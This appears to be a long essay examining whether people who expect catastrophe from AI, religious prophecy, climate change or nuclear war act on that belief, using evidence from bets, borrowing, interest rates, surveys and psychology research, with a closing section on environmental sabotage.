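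Leaving a field unharvested is good evidence of belief, because a farmer who is only pretending will still need to eat in winter. Millerites also paid off their debts before the day they expected the world to end, because they believed God would judge them and did not want to owe anyone anything when he did. Someone who thought only about money would have put off paying any debt due after that day, expecting never to have to pay it.

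### When nobody knows the date

The Adventists in San Francisco also had an apocalyptic belief, on average putting the chance that Judgement Day would come within their lifetimes at about 40%. But this belief should have had almost no effect on their choices in the experiment. Spread evenly over 40 years, a 40% risk is about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% in four weeks. An Adventist who would otherwise have waited four weeks for $7 should have asked for less than a cent more.

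The same goes for AI researchers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, just over 10% within a decade, comes to less than 0.1% in any four weeks. Offering him a choice between $5 today and $7 next month would therefore reveal nothing about his fears. Detecting a belief like his requires looking at decisions that take decades to pay off, such as how much to put into a pension.

In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod compared the American saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. Slemrod later compared rich countries and found that people saved less where more of them expected a world war. In 1993, he and the political scientist Bruce Russett used a survey of individual Americans to link the fading fear of nuclear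 war to higher personal saving.

The three studies agree, but none can show that fear of war changed how much people saved. The Doomsday Clock moved rarely, while taxes, inflation and the age of the population, which also affect saving, changed constantly. Countries that differ in their fear of war also differ in their pensions and banks. Among individuals, a gloomy temperament could lead someone both to expect a war and to put off saving.

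There are anecdotes on both sides about people who worry about AI, but they don't show what most such people do with their money. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. But the economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years.

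People who expect powerful AI won't necessarily save less. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the income from that work depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. People who expect this have a reason to build up wealth beforehand. A woman who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a future in which owners prosper and workers do not might save more than her neighbours, and people couldn't tell from her savings alone that she fears AI.

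### "Then short the market"

Critics often tell people who expect AI to kill everyone that they should short the stock market. An investor who shorts a share borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. He cannot collect if everyone is dead by then, and the same is true of any bet that pays only after extinction.

A short sale could pay off before the end if other investors became frightened and prices fell while there was still time to spend the money. The short seller is therefore betting on what other people will come to think, and when. Shares in AI companies might soar until just before the catastrophe, because a system that is about to become dangerous may be extremely profitable first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, regard share prices as a poor gauge of expectations about AI for a related reason.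 The prospect of AI that does what people want may raise share prices, the prospect of AI that kills everyone should lower them, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger.

Caplan avoided the problem by paying first. In January 2017, he gave Yudkowsky $100. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, or if somebody deliberately ended the world using an AI they controlled. If AI that no human controls has wiped everyone out, Caplan loses his $100, which Yudkowsky will have been able to use beforehand.

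Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. It hardly differs in financial terms. Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would stay below that level. He would have bet on the same terms against the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended.

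A borrower who could have got the same money elsewhere at a real rate of 1% should accept Caplan's terms only if he puts the chance of never having to repay above about 43%. Yudkowsky accepted them, but this is weak evidence that he thought the chance was that high, partly because the sum was only $100. He also had another reason to bet. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against Donald Trump becoming president and one against the program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go, whereas Caplan had won every bet he had made. Yudkowsky explained that he wanted to exploit Caplan's gift for winning by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

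Greg Colbourn has risked more on the same idea. He expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) within five years, and thought it had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes his prepaid bet, which runs to the end of 2027, against an opponent who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million and wanted the winnings for animal charities. In 2026 Colbourn also accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Because the loan lasts less than four years, he is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year on top of inflation.

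In these bets, the optimist pays the pessimist now and is repaid later if the world survives. This is awkward for both sides. If the pessimist sets the money aside to repay it, he gets no benefit from having it early. If he spends it, the optimist may not be repaid, because the pessimist has made no plans for the 2030s.

### Borrowing and spending early

Caplan thinks no bet is necessary, because anyone can borrow from a bank. "If doomers took their pessimistic view seriously, they obviously would so borrow," he writes. This is the sincerity version of the argument applied to borrowing instead of bombing. It is a far better test, because borrowing is legal, most adults can do it, and a person who expects to die before the repayment date expects never to repay the loan.

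Whether a loan is worth taking depends on how likely the borrower thinks she is to have to repay it. Suppose she cares only about the expected repayment and could otherwise earn nothing above inflation on her money. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of being alive in ten years, the loan is worth taking only if she would then owe less than £111 in today's money for every £100 borrowed, a real interest rate of about 1.1% a year. This limit is very different for other probabilities.

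| Credence in extinction | Highest real interest rate at which the loan pays |
|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.1% a year |
| 5% within one year | 5.3% a year |
| 50% within ten years | 7.2% a year |
| 90% within five years | 58% a year |

Few banks will lend to an individual without security at 1.1% above inflation, so someone with Hubinger's credence is right not to borrow. For someone as pessimistic as Colbourn, credit card debt would be cheap, and Caplan's "obviously" is much closer to the truth.

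Even a very pessimistic person may have other reasons to stay out of debt. A loan would leave her poorer if she survives, and she may fear bankruptcy at 50 more than she wants an extra holiday at 40. Some people also do not want to spend their last years on luxuries. If she hopes to reduce the danger, she will plan mainly for futures in which people still have a chance, and in those she will need her savings and good credit. A defender of Caplan could reply that she should then borrow to pay for safety research. That would make sense if she knew of research that more money would speed up, but not if she thinks nothing can be done.

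A bet is simpler when both sides expect to be alive to settle it. On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people on X agreed to bet on whether AI would cause explosive growth in the American economy. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that real output per person in the United States would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. At these odds, betting on such growth is worthwhile for someone who puts its chance above 20%. But money may matter less to the winners in a much richer world, so people who bet on growth for the money may need to be rather more confident than that.

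### What interest rates reveal

If enough people with enough money expected the world to end soon, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow and colleagues show how large the effect should be. Suppose a saver would lend £100 for a year at 1% above inflation if she were certain to be there to collect. If she comes to believe there is a 5% chance of extinction during the year, she has to ask for £101 ÷ 0.95, or about £106.30, to expect the same £101. Her required rate rises from 1% to 6.3%, slightly more than 5 percentage points.

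The general formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g the growth rate of consumption, and σ a measure of how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. The term ρ stands for impatience, and the risk of extinction enters here. If β measures ordinary patience and δ is now the chance of surviving the year, then ρ = −ln(βδ). With δ = 0.95, extinction risk adds −ln(0.95), or 0.051, which again comes to about 5 points.

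Expected growth raises interest rates too, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, growth of 1% a year goes with a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year, which some forecasters think AI could produce, goes with a rate of 31%. Since expecting extinction also raises rates, we could not tell from a sudden rise whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction. But if rates stay low, the investors who hold most of the money in the market presumably expect neither soon.

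In the forum post that their paper grew from, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low and showed no sign that markets expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth did not show up in interest rates.

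Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group do not expect to die within a few years, but much weaker evidence against a modest fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction spread over 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate, and a change in government borrowing or in the number of people nearing retirement could easily hide that. Rates also depend on how much money investors move rather than how many of them are worried, so a few thousand worried researchers can hardly affect them, however sure they are.

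*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for changes in interest rates rather than at their level. The July 2026 version examines the yields on American government bonds (the interest that buyers earn) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move the price of bonds that have nothing else to do with AI.

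Yields fell rather than rose. At some maturities the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point and lasted for about six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later around the time of each one. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields barely changed around the other 13.

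Thirty dates is a small sample, and other news was moving the bond market throughout. When Andrews and Farboodi used a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and corrected for the number of bonds they had tested, chance alone would have produced a change this large about 4% of the time. With a 30-day window on either side, the figure was 13%. The result for the 17 "faster" releases was stronger, at under 1% and 4%. A second method, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave weaker results throughout. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

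Growing fear of extinction should raise yields, but they fell. On the simplest economic model, the average release either made investors expect about 0.05 points less consumption growth each year or lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for evidence of faster AI progress to make people both less afraid of AI and less hopeful about it, so Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. One is that gains from AI go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want to put it in safe bonds.

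Maresca's later model gives a similar result. Growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the model is roughly right, interest rates can be low even when people expect a lot from AI, so we can't infer from low rates that advanced AI is far off.

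Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones to check whether changing fears of extinction could account for the whole movement. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Around the model releases, the ratio for long-term bonds did shift, but the change was only marginally significant. Investors must therefore have been reacting at least partly to something they expected to live through, such as lower inflation.

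## Why do many people who expect catastrophe do little about it?

Investors as a group show little sign of expecting the end soon, but many ordinary people say they do. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022, and 39% said that "we are living in the end times". The share was 76% in the historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelical Protestants and 23% among people with no religion.

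Most of the about 100 million Americans who believe they are living in the end times evidently do not, unlike Harold Camping's followers, expect the world to end shortly. In the same survey, only one adult in ten thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Christians have often used "the end times" for an era that began with Jesus and has no known length, so someone can believe she is living in it and still have good reason to make long-term plans.

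The share of people who expect the world to end in their lifetime varies with the survey's sample and wording. Baptist Standard's *End of the world?* reports an earlier LifeWay Research survey in which 11% of 1,600 people agreed that it would. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) put the share at nearly one in three in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They specifically recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people for their sample of 1,409 Americans, so the figure may not hold for the whole country.

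Young people's fear is more often about the climate. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. According to *How children make sense of climate change*, 56% of them believed that "humanity is doomed". *Hope and Fear* reports that three-quarters found the future frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children. In a later study of 32 countries, 46% were very or extremely worried about climate change, compared with about 60% in Hickman's survey, according to *Scoping review*. The statement about doom gave no date and did not define doom, so some of those who agreed may have been expressing a mood more than a forecast.

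### How well belief predicts conduct

Nobody has followed a large group of people who expect the end of the world to see what they do about it. The best evidence is about a milder belief, that the climate is changing. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. It expressed each link with this belief as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each predicts the other perfectly.

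| What the studies measured | Correlation with belief in climate change |
|---|---|
| Willingness to put the environment before the economy | 0.38 |
| Support for climate policies | 0.32 |
| Intention to act in private, for example by saving energy | 0.32 |
| Intention to act in public | 0.25 |
| Support for a carbon tax or carbon trading | 0.21 |
| Public acts, such as petitioning or giving to a campaign | 0.19 |
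| Private acts, such as recycling | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.17 is small. Guessing from people's recycling whether they believe in climate change would be little more accurate than tossing a coin. If belief and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more convinced half also belong to the half that does more in private, compared with about 45% of the less convinced half.

Beliefs about catastrophe predict people's answers less well when the question is more concrete and agreeing would cost them more. Many people say the environment matters more than the economy, but fewer of them support a tax they would have to pay.

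Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth (2018) followed 600 American adults for a year and grouped them by their climate beliefs into the "Highly Concerned", the "Cautiously Worried" and the "Skeptical". The highly concerned gave the most support to government climate policies but were the least likely to report acting themselves. The sceptics opposed the policies but reported the most green behaviour. This is a single study, and it conflicts with the average result in Hornsey's collection, where believers do slightly more. The result is still plausible, since people also use less energy to save money and recycle because the council collects the bottles.

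*Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs and behaviors* (Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the beliefs and behavior of 4,635 people in 55 countries, who could plant real trees by completing up to eight pages of a tedious task. A statistical model using 19 facts about each person and country, such as age, politics and trust in climate scientists, accounted for 57% of the differences in belief but only 10% of the differences in how many pages people completed. Left-wing people were more likely to believe in climate change but did no more of the task. Age was the best predictor of pages completed, with older people completing more.

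### A general belief and a particular act

Psychologists met this problem long before they studied the climate. In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only when both are equally specific. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women what they thought of birth control and then recorded who used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with their use of the pill. A woman could approve of birth control but not use the pill because she was trying for a baby. The correlation was 0.57 for their attitude to using the pill during those two years.

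Believing that climate change is real is much more general than intending to take the bus on Monday, just as approving of birth control is more general than taking the pill. Whether someone takes the bus also depends on whether there is one, what it costs and whether they have a child to drop off on the way. Signing a petition, a public act, doesn't depend on such things. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that these obstacles may be why intentions and behaviour differ more for private acts than for public ones.

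People can also believe the climate is changing without caring much about it. *The relationship of environmental concern with public and private pro-environmental behaviours*, another meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), measured concern with a questionnaire about how fragile people think nature is and how much harm they think humans do to it. Scores correlated at 0.35 with private behaviour and 0.27 with public behaviour, both higher than Hornsey's figures for belief. The two sets of studies differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that part of the gap between belief and action comes from people who accept the facts but aren't very concerned.

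Most of this research also relies on people's own accounts of what they do. In 2014, Christine Kormos and Robert Gifford pooled studies that had compared such accounts with records or observation, and found a correlation of about 0.46, which leaves almost four-fifths of the variation in actual behaviour unexplained. The link between belief and behaviour will look weaker than it is if people misremember at random, but stronger if convinced environmentalists exaggerate how much they do.

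### Believing that nothing would help

An efficacy belief is a person's belief that an action would work and that they can carry it out. Such beliefs are central to a theory of frightening messages that Kim Witte, who studied health campaigns, published in 1992. In her view, people first judge how serious a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems slight, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. Suppose a leaflet persuades a man that radon, a radioactive gas, is seeping into his cellar. If he thinks that a fan would clear it and that he could get one fitted, he will try to get rid of the gas. If he doubts either, he will try to reduce his fear instead, perhaps by deciding that the leaflet exaggerates.

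There is good experimental evidence that fear is more useful when people know what to do, but much weaker evidence that it backfires when they don't. Witte and Mike Allen reviewed the research in 2000 and found both effects. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analysed only the few experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response and measured behaviour. In those, a more frightening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger review, covering more than 27,000 participants. They found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average, and a greater one when they also told people how to protect themselves, but they found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

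Most of these experiments were about risks such as smoking or cancer, where people can protect themselves by acting. A person acting alone cannot remove the threat of nuclear war. In her 1987 review of how Americans reacted to that threat, the psychologist Susan Fiske found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, although they expected to die if it came. Activists were more likely to think that ordinary citizens could make a difference. In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared campaigners against nuclear weapons with survivalists, who stocked shelters. Both groups took the danger seriously, but the campaigners thought people could prevent a war and the survivalists thought they could live through one.

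A person can also think that an action would work if everybody took part but that her own share makes no difference. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) cites research finding that people who think they are capable of green behaviour do more of it at home, while those who think their own contribution helps a group succeed are more likely to take part in public action.

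The thought that one person's emissions make no difference may be mistaken. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that a man who takes a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive does no harm, because the climate would be the same if he had stayed at home. But in 2011 John Nolt divided the expected damage from climate change among the people who cause it, and estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions will seriously harm or kill one or two people. The estimate is rough, but it shows why one person's small effect on the climate can still matter, since even a tiny change in temperature affects billions of people.

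Still, the same person can usually do something more effective than staying at home on Sunday. If Hall's highly concerned group thought that only governments could cut emissions enough, it made sense for them to support policies and neglect recycling. We can't tell from their answers whether they reasoned this way or were excusing themselves. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many ways of encouraging people to act, found that showing people their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. Perhaps seeing the figure reminded them how little they contributed to the problem.

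Selfishness explains less of this inaction than one might expect. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, people played economic games in which each player earns the most by letting the others contribute. Those who cooperated more in the games also reported more green behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.10.

### Numbing, avoidance and ordinary life

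The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered emotional numbing as an explanation. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could see clearly what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them from being overwhelmed. He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a bomb, arguing that whole societies had numbed themselves to live with nuclear weapons.

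The survivors' accounts are strong evidence of numbing during a disaster, but it is much harder to test whether people who are waiting for one also become numb. An American who said in 1985 that he rarely thought about nuclear war may have been avoiding a subject he could not bear, or he may have considered war unlikely. Fiske's review found that Americans generally did think it unlikely, so numbing isn't needed to explain why most of them rarely worried. To show that someone is avoiding the subject, a researcher would need further evidence, such as distress when it comes up or a habit of leaving the room when missiles are on the news.

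*Climate change boredom* found that people who believed more strongly in climate change were less bored by the subject and said they were more willing to act. This is a little evidence against the idea that believers are usually numb, but boredom is different from numbness, and people who say they are willing to act may not do so.

People may also be too busy to act. A nurse who works nights and has two children may believe that the climate is heading for disaster but have no evening free for a meeting about it. Kim, Eom and colleagues (2024) describe earlier research in which better-off people's support for climate action more closely matched their beliefs about climate change. The likely reason is that people with money and time can act on more of what they believe. However, most of those studies measured support by asking people about it.

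Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic, and found that their concern about the climate had hardly fallen. That is evidence against one version of this explanation, in which people have a limited supply of worry and a new fear drives out an old one. Other demands may leave people just as afraid but with less time to act.

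### Does distress stop people from acting?

Anxiety about the climate can leave people feeling too helpless to act, which the environmental philosopher Glenn Albrecht calls "eco-paralysis". Matthew Billet, lead author of the study of end-of-world beliefs, said in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

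On average, however, anxious people do more. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* pooled 20 studies with 34,206 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and green behaviour, higher than Hornsey's figures for belief. The correlation was 0.36 for activism and other collective acts, and 0.22 for private ones. The researchers had expected a stronger link among adolescents than adults, but it was weaker (0.18 for adolescents, 0.30 for adults). Adults have more money and can vote, which may be why their anxiety more often leads to action. A separate meta-analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues, described in idw's *Study* (2025), also linked climate anxiety to more action and to lower well-being.

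These averages hide large differences between studies. The first meta-analysis estimates that the true correlation in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.61, so in some groups, more anxious people may well do less. An average correlation also doesn't rule out that moderate worry moves people to act while severe distress stops them.

A correlation also can't show that anxiety leads to action. People who care a lot about nature are likely both to worry about it and to campaign for it. Campaigning may also make people anxious, because they read the reports and spend time with other worried people. Studies that survey the same people more than once can at least show which change came first. In a University of Waikato thesis, Ritika Mala used two waves of a survey of 13,918 New Zealanders and found partial support for influence in both directions. Belief in climate change predicted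 personal action a year later, and action predicted belief.

Only an experiment that frightens a random subset of people can show whether fear changes what they do. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran one with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of 11 messages or exercises about the climate, or read an unrelated literary passage. One of the messages was entirely bleak and was designed to induce negative emotions about the consequences of climate change.

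Participants then said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could choose to search through pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree. Todorova and colleagues later analysed this tree-planting task.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. But people who read it planted fewer trees than those who read the literary passage. Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, the doom message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies.

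Vlasceanu and colleagues mention despair as a possible explanation for the drop in tree planting, since planting a tree may seem futile beside a problem so large, but they did not test it. They also noticed that the exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. A participant who has already spent several minutes on a grim text may just want to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, though they treat that analysis as exploratory. In every group, participants who were willing to share the fact also planted more trees on average, so sharing doesn't seem to have substituted for effort.

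The experiment therefore shows that a frightening message can encourage an easy act and discourage a tedious one within fifteen minutes. It can't show what happens to people who have expected the worst for years, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to that condition.

### Despair and acceptance

Someone who expects a catastrophe but does nothing about it may be in despair, may have concluded that nothing they could do would help, or may have accepted what is coming. Their inaction looks the same to others in each case.

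Someone who expects catastrophe may do nothing because he sees no useful act or because he is in despair, and one way to tell which is by his reaction to good news. Suppose a friend tells him that a bill that would halve the danger is two votes short in the legislature, and that his own representative is undecided. If he had been inactive because he saw no useful act, he will now write to the representative, because a letter is more likely to make a difference. His belief in the danger hasn't changed. If he is in despair, he may not be able to take the news in. Hopeless people tend to expect every effort to fail, and often they have lost interest in things they used to care about. He may need rest, company or a doctor more than a better argument.

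People can accept that a catastrophe may come and carry on with ordinary life. When the writer C. S. Lewis was asked in 1948 how people should live in an atomic age, he answered that everyone had been going to die before the bomb existed, and often unpleasantly. "Let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things," he wrote, and his examples included working, teaching, and bathing the children. Lewis was calm about the bomb and objected to letting fear of it take over the rest of life, but his advice doesn't rule out campaigning against it.

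Religious belief can make it easier to stay calm about catastrophe. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies that compared people who expect literally to live after death with people who hope to live on through what they leave behind. The first group found the end of the world easier to accept. This makes sense because the end of the world would destroy the children and books through which the second group hoped to live on, but not a soul in heaven.

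Those who think God will bring about the end may also see prevention as pointless or even impious. In Billet's study, participants read about a global danger, such as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated AI, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, like martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget. According to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), people who expected a divinely caused end were less willing to support these measures, while people who thought the end was near were more willing. The researchers were puzzled that those who thought the end would be a good thing also gave more support. This suggests that people who welcome the end won't necessarily just wait for it. But participants were only saying what governments should do, and didn't have to give up anything themselves.

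### "Death with Dignity"

Among people who expect AI to kill everyone, the best-known advice on how to carry on came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making powerful AI safe, that survival was unattainable, and that people should therefore try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that it is, but few readers took that answer at face value.

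The post does not tell people to stop working, despite its title. Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's odds of survival, s/(1 − s), where s is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one point, so raising s from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 66.7%.

Under the test for when an act is worth its cost, (p − q)V > C, with V at 1,000, the first achievement is worth 1 and the second about 167. If the cost is 5, the first isn't worth doing, even though it earns a full point. But for someone choosing what to do next, the starting probability is fixed, so whichever project raises the probability of survival most also earns the most dignity. The new scale changes how her options feel, but not how she should rank them. A researcher who thinks survival is almost hopeless can add hardly any percentage points to its probability, but she can earn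 dignity at the same rate as anyone else. Yudkowsky says openly that this is part of the purpose, and advises readers not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably won't get.

He also warns them against the opposite mistake of inventing a clever scheme and then acting as if it were sure to work. Someone who assumes an unlikely rescue will make plans that don't fit her actual situation.

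Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied within days in a post subtitled "Against Motivation Via Dignity Points". Turner did not dispute that humanity might well be doomed, but he thought dignity was the wrong thing to work for. People trying to prevent a catastrophe care about their friends, strangers and the future that everyone could have had, and he urged them to face what they stood to lose and let that motivate them. Dignity points are a stand-in for these things, and someone who works for points may come to prefer what looks dignified to what helps.

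Which of them is right probably depends on the reader. Turner's advice suits people who can think about losing everything they love and still work, but people overwhelmed by that thought may do better with a smaller goal. Neither post includes evidence of how readers fared, and I know of no study that compares the two approaches.

In "Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity" (December 2025), Yudkowsky describes how he stays sane while expecting the end of the world. His suggestions include not making the end of the world about oneself. He also suggests deciding to be sane, but admits that this may not be teachable.

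In reported cases, people with this fear have made quite different choices. In 2025 Forbes described students who had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because of AI. One, who had doubted that she would live to graduate, went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Julia Wise, who has long worked in the effective altruism movement, was raising three children when she wrote in "Raising children on the eve of AI" (2024) that she felt she was living in "some kind of twilight world", unsure whether things were about to get much better or much worse.

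A student who leaves university may hope to prevent a catastrophe, or she may merely expect AI to make her degree worthless. Having children is equally hard to interpret. A mother who puts the danger at 20% thinks her children will most likely grow up, and she may think that even a short childhood is worth having. Journalists report on people who have changed their lives, but we don't know how many people with the same fears have changed nothing. ORI's *The End of the World*, from a research project on public attitudes to human extinction that began in May 2025, calls the existing scientific literature "scanty".

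### Is it ever too late?

Climate activists have had a similar dispute. In 2015 the writer Roy Scranton published *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene*. As a soldier in Iraq, he had coped with fear by imagining his own death every morning and accepting it. He argued that people must now accept the death of their civilisation in the same way, because it is already dead and they can adapt only once they understand this.

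In his 2019 New Yorker essay "What If We Stopped Pretending?", Jonathan Franzen thought that humanity would certainly fail to keep global warming below two degrees, the limit governments had set, and that campaigners should stop telling people otherwise. He wanted them to put more effort into things that could still succeed, such as protecting a particular wild place or strengthening a town's institutions.

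Andreas Malm, a Swedish campaigner better known for defending sabotage, attacks both writers in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*. According to *Is sabotage needed to save the Earth?* (Martin, 2021), Malm despises their unwillingness to cut their own excessive energy use. He argues that fatalism is never justified, because however bad things get, efforts to stop them getting worse will still lengthen some people's lives.

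The earlier test defined V as the value of averting a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. That assumption doesn't hold in Malm's reasoning, because climate damage can be more or less severe. If warming is certain to pass two degrees, an effort to prevent that is worth nothing, but an effort that holds warming to 2.4 degrees rather than 2.5 still prevents whatever harm the last tenth of a degree would have done. So a person who becomes 100% sure of disaster can have as much reason to act as they did before they were sure.

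This description is a little unfair to Franzen. He wrote that half measures were better than none, because they would make the effects of warming less severe for a time and delay the point of no return, but he denied that they would matter in the long run. He thought that once warming went far enough, the climate would keep changing by itself, and it would then make little difference how far humanity had overshot. The dispute is therefore partly about physics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, finds that every increment of warming increases the risks, and it doesn't treat two degrees as a point of no return. That evidence favors Malm, although some parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, may have thresholds of their own.

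His conclusion is still too broad if it is about individuals. Even if it is always worthwhile for humanity to prevent further harm, not every person must always try. Trying still takes time and energy, and a sick or exhausted campaigner may reasonably decide that she has done enough.

Reducing the damage from climate change is worthwhile even if some of it is inevitable, but this argument is harder to apply to extinction, which can't be partial. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone can't hope to make the extinction less severe, but she might be able to delay it. A delay of one day would give the eight billion people alive about 22 million more years of life in total. Her work could therefore be worthwhile despite her certainty about the outcome, provided she could find a way to delay it by a day.

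## How often does fear of catastrophe lead to sabotage or violence?

In a March 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, John Lanchester called it "strange and striking" that climate activists had not committed any acts of terrorism. He thought they felt as strongly as animal rights activists did, and that petrol stations and SUVs were easy targets. He calculated that fifty people vandalising four SUVs each a night could damage 6,000 in a month, and that SUVs would soon start to disappear from London.

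Lanchester suggested that activists might be too nice or too educated for terrorism, though he added that terrorists are often highly educated. Or perhaps even the most committed activists "on some level can't quite bring themselves to believe in" climate change. He noticed a similar reluctance in himself. He did not want to think about climate change, just as he had spent decades trying not to think about nuclear war.

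Lanchester's second explanation is a mild form of the sincerity version, in which activists aren't lying but only half believe in the danger. He did not consider that an activist might fully believe in it and still think vandalism is wrong or useless. That possibility is easy to overlook if you think, as he did, that terrorism is "by far the modern world's most effective form of political action" for an individual.

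### Exceptions to Lanchester's remark

American environmentalists had destroyed a good deal of property before 2007. Butler (2021), in *A Coal Mine for Every Wildfire*, writes that in early 2001 the FBI listed environmental terrorism as the main domestic threat to the United States. The FBI blamed the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front for more than 600 crimes between 1996 and 2002, most of them arson, and put the damage at $43 million. In 1998 the Earth Liberation Front set fire to a Colorado ski resort to protest against building in lynx habitat, causing $12 million of damage. The group tried to avoid hurting people or animals.

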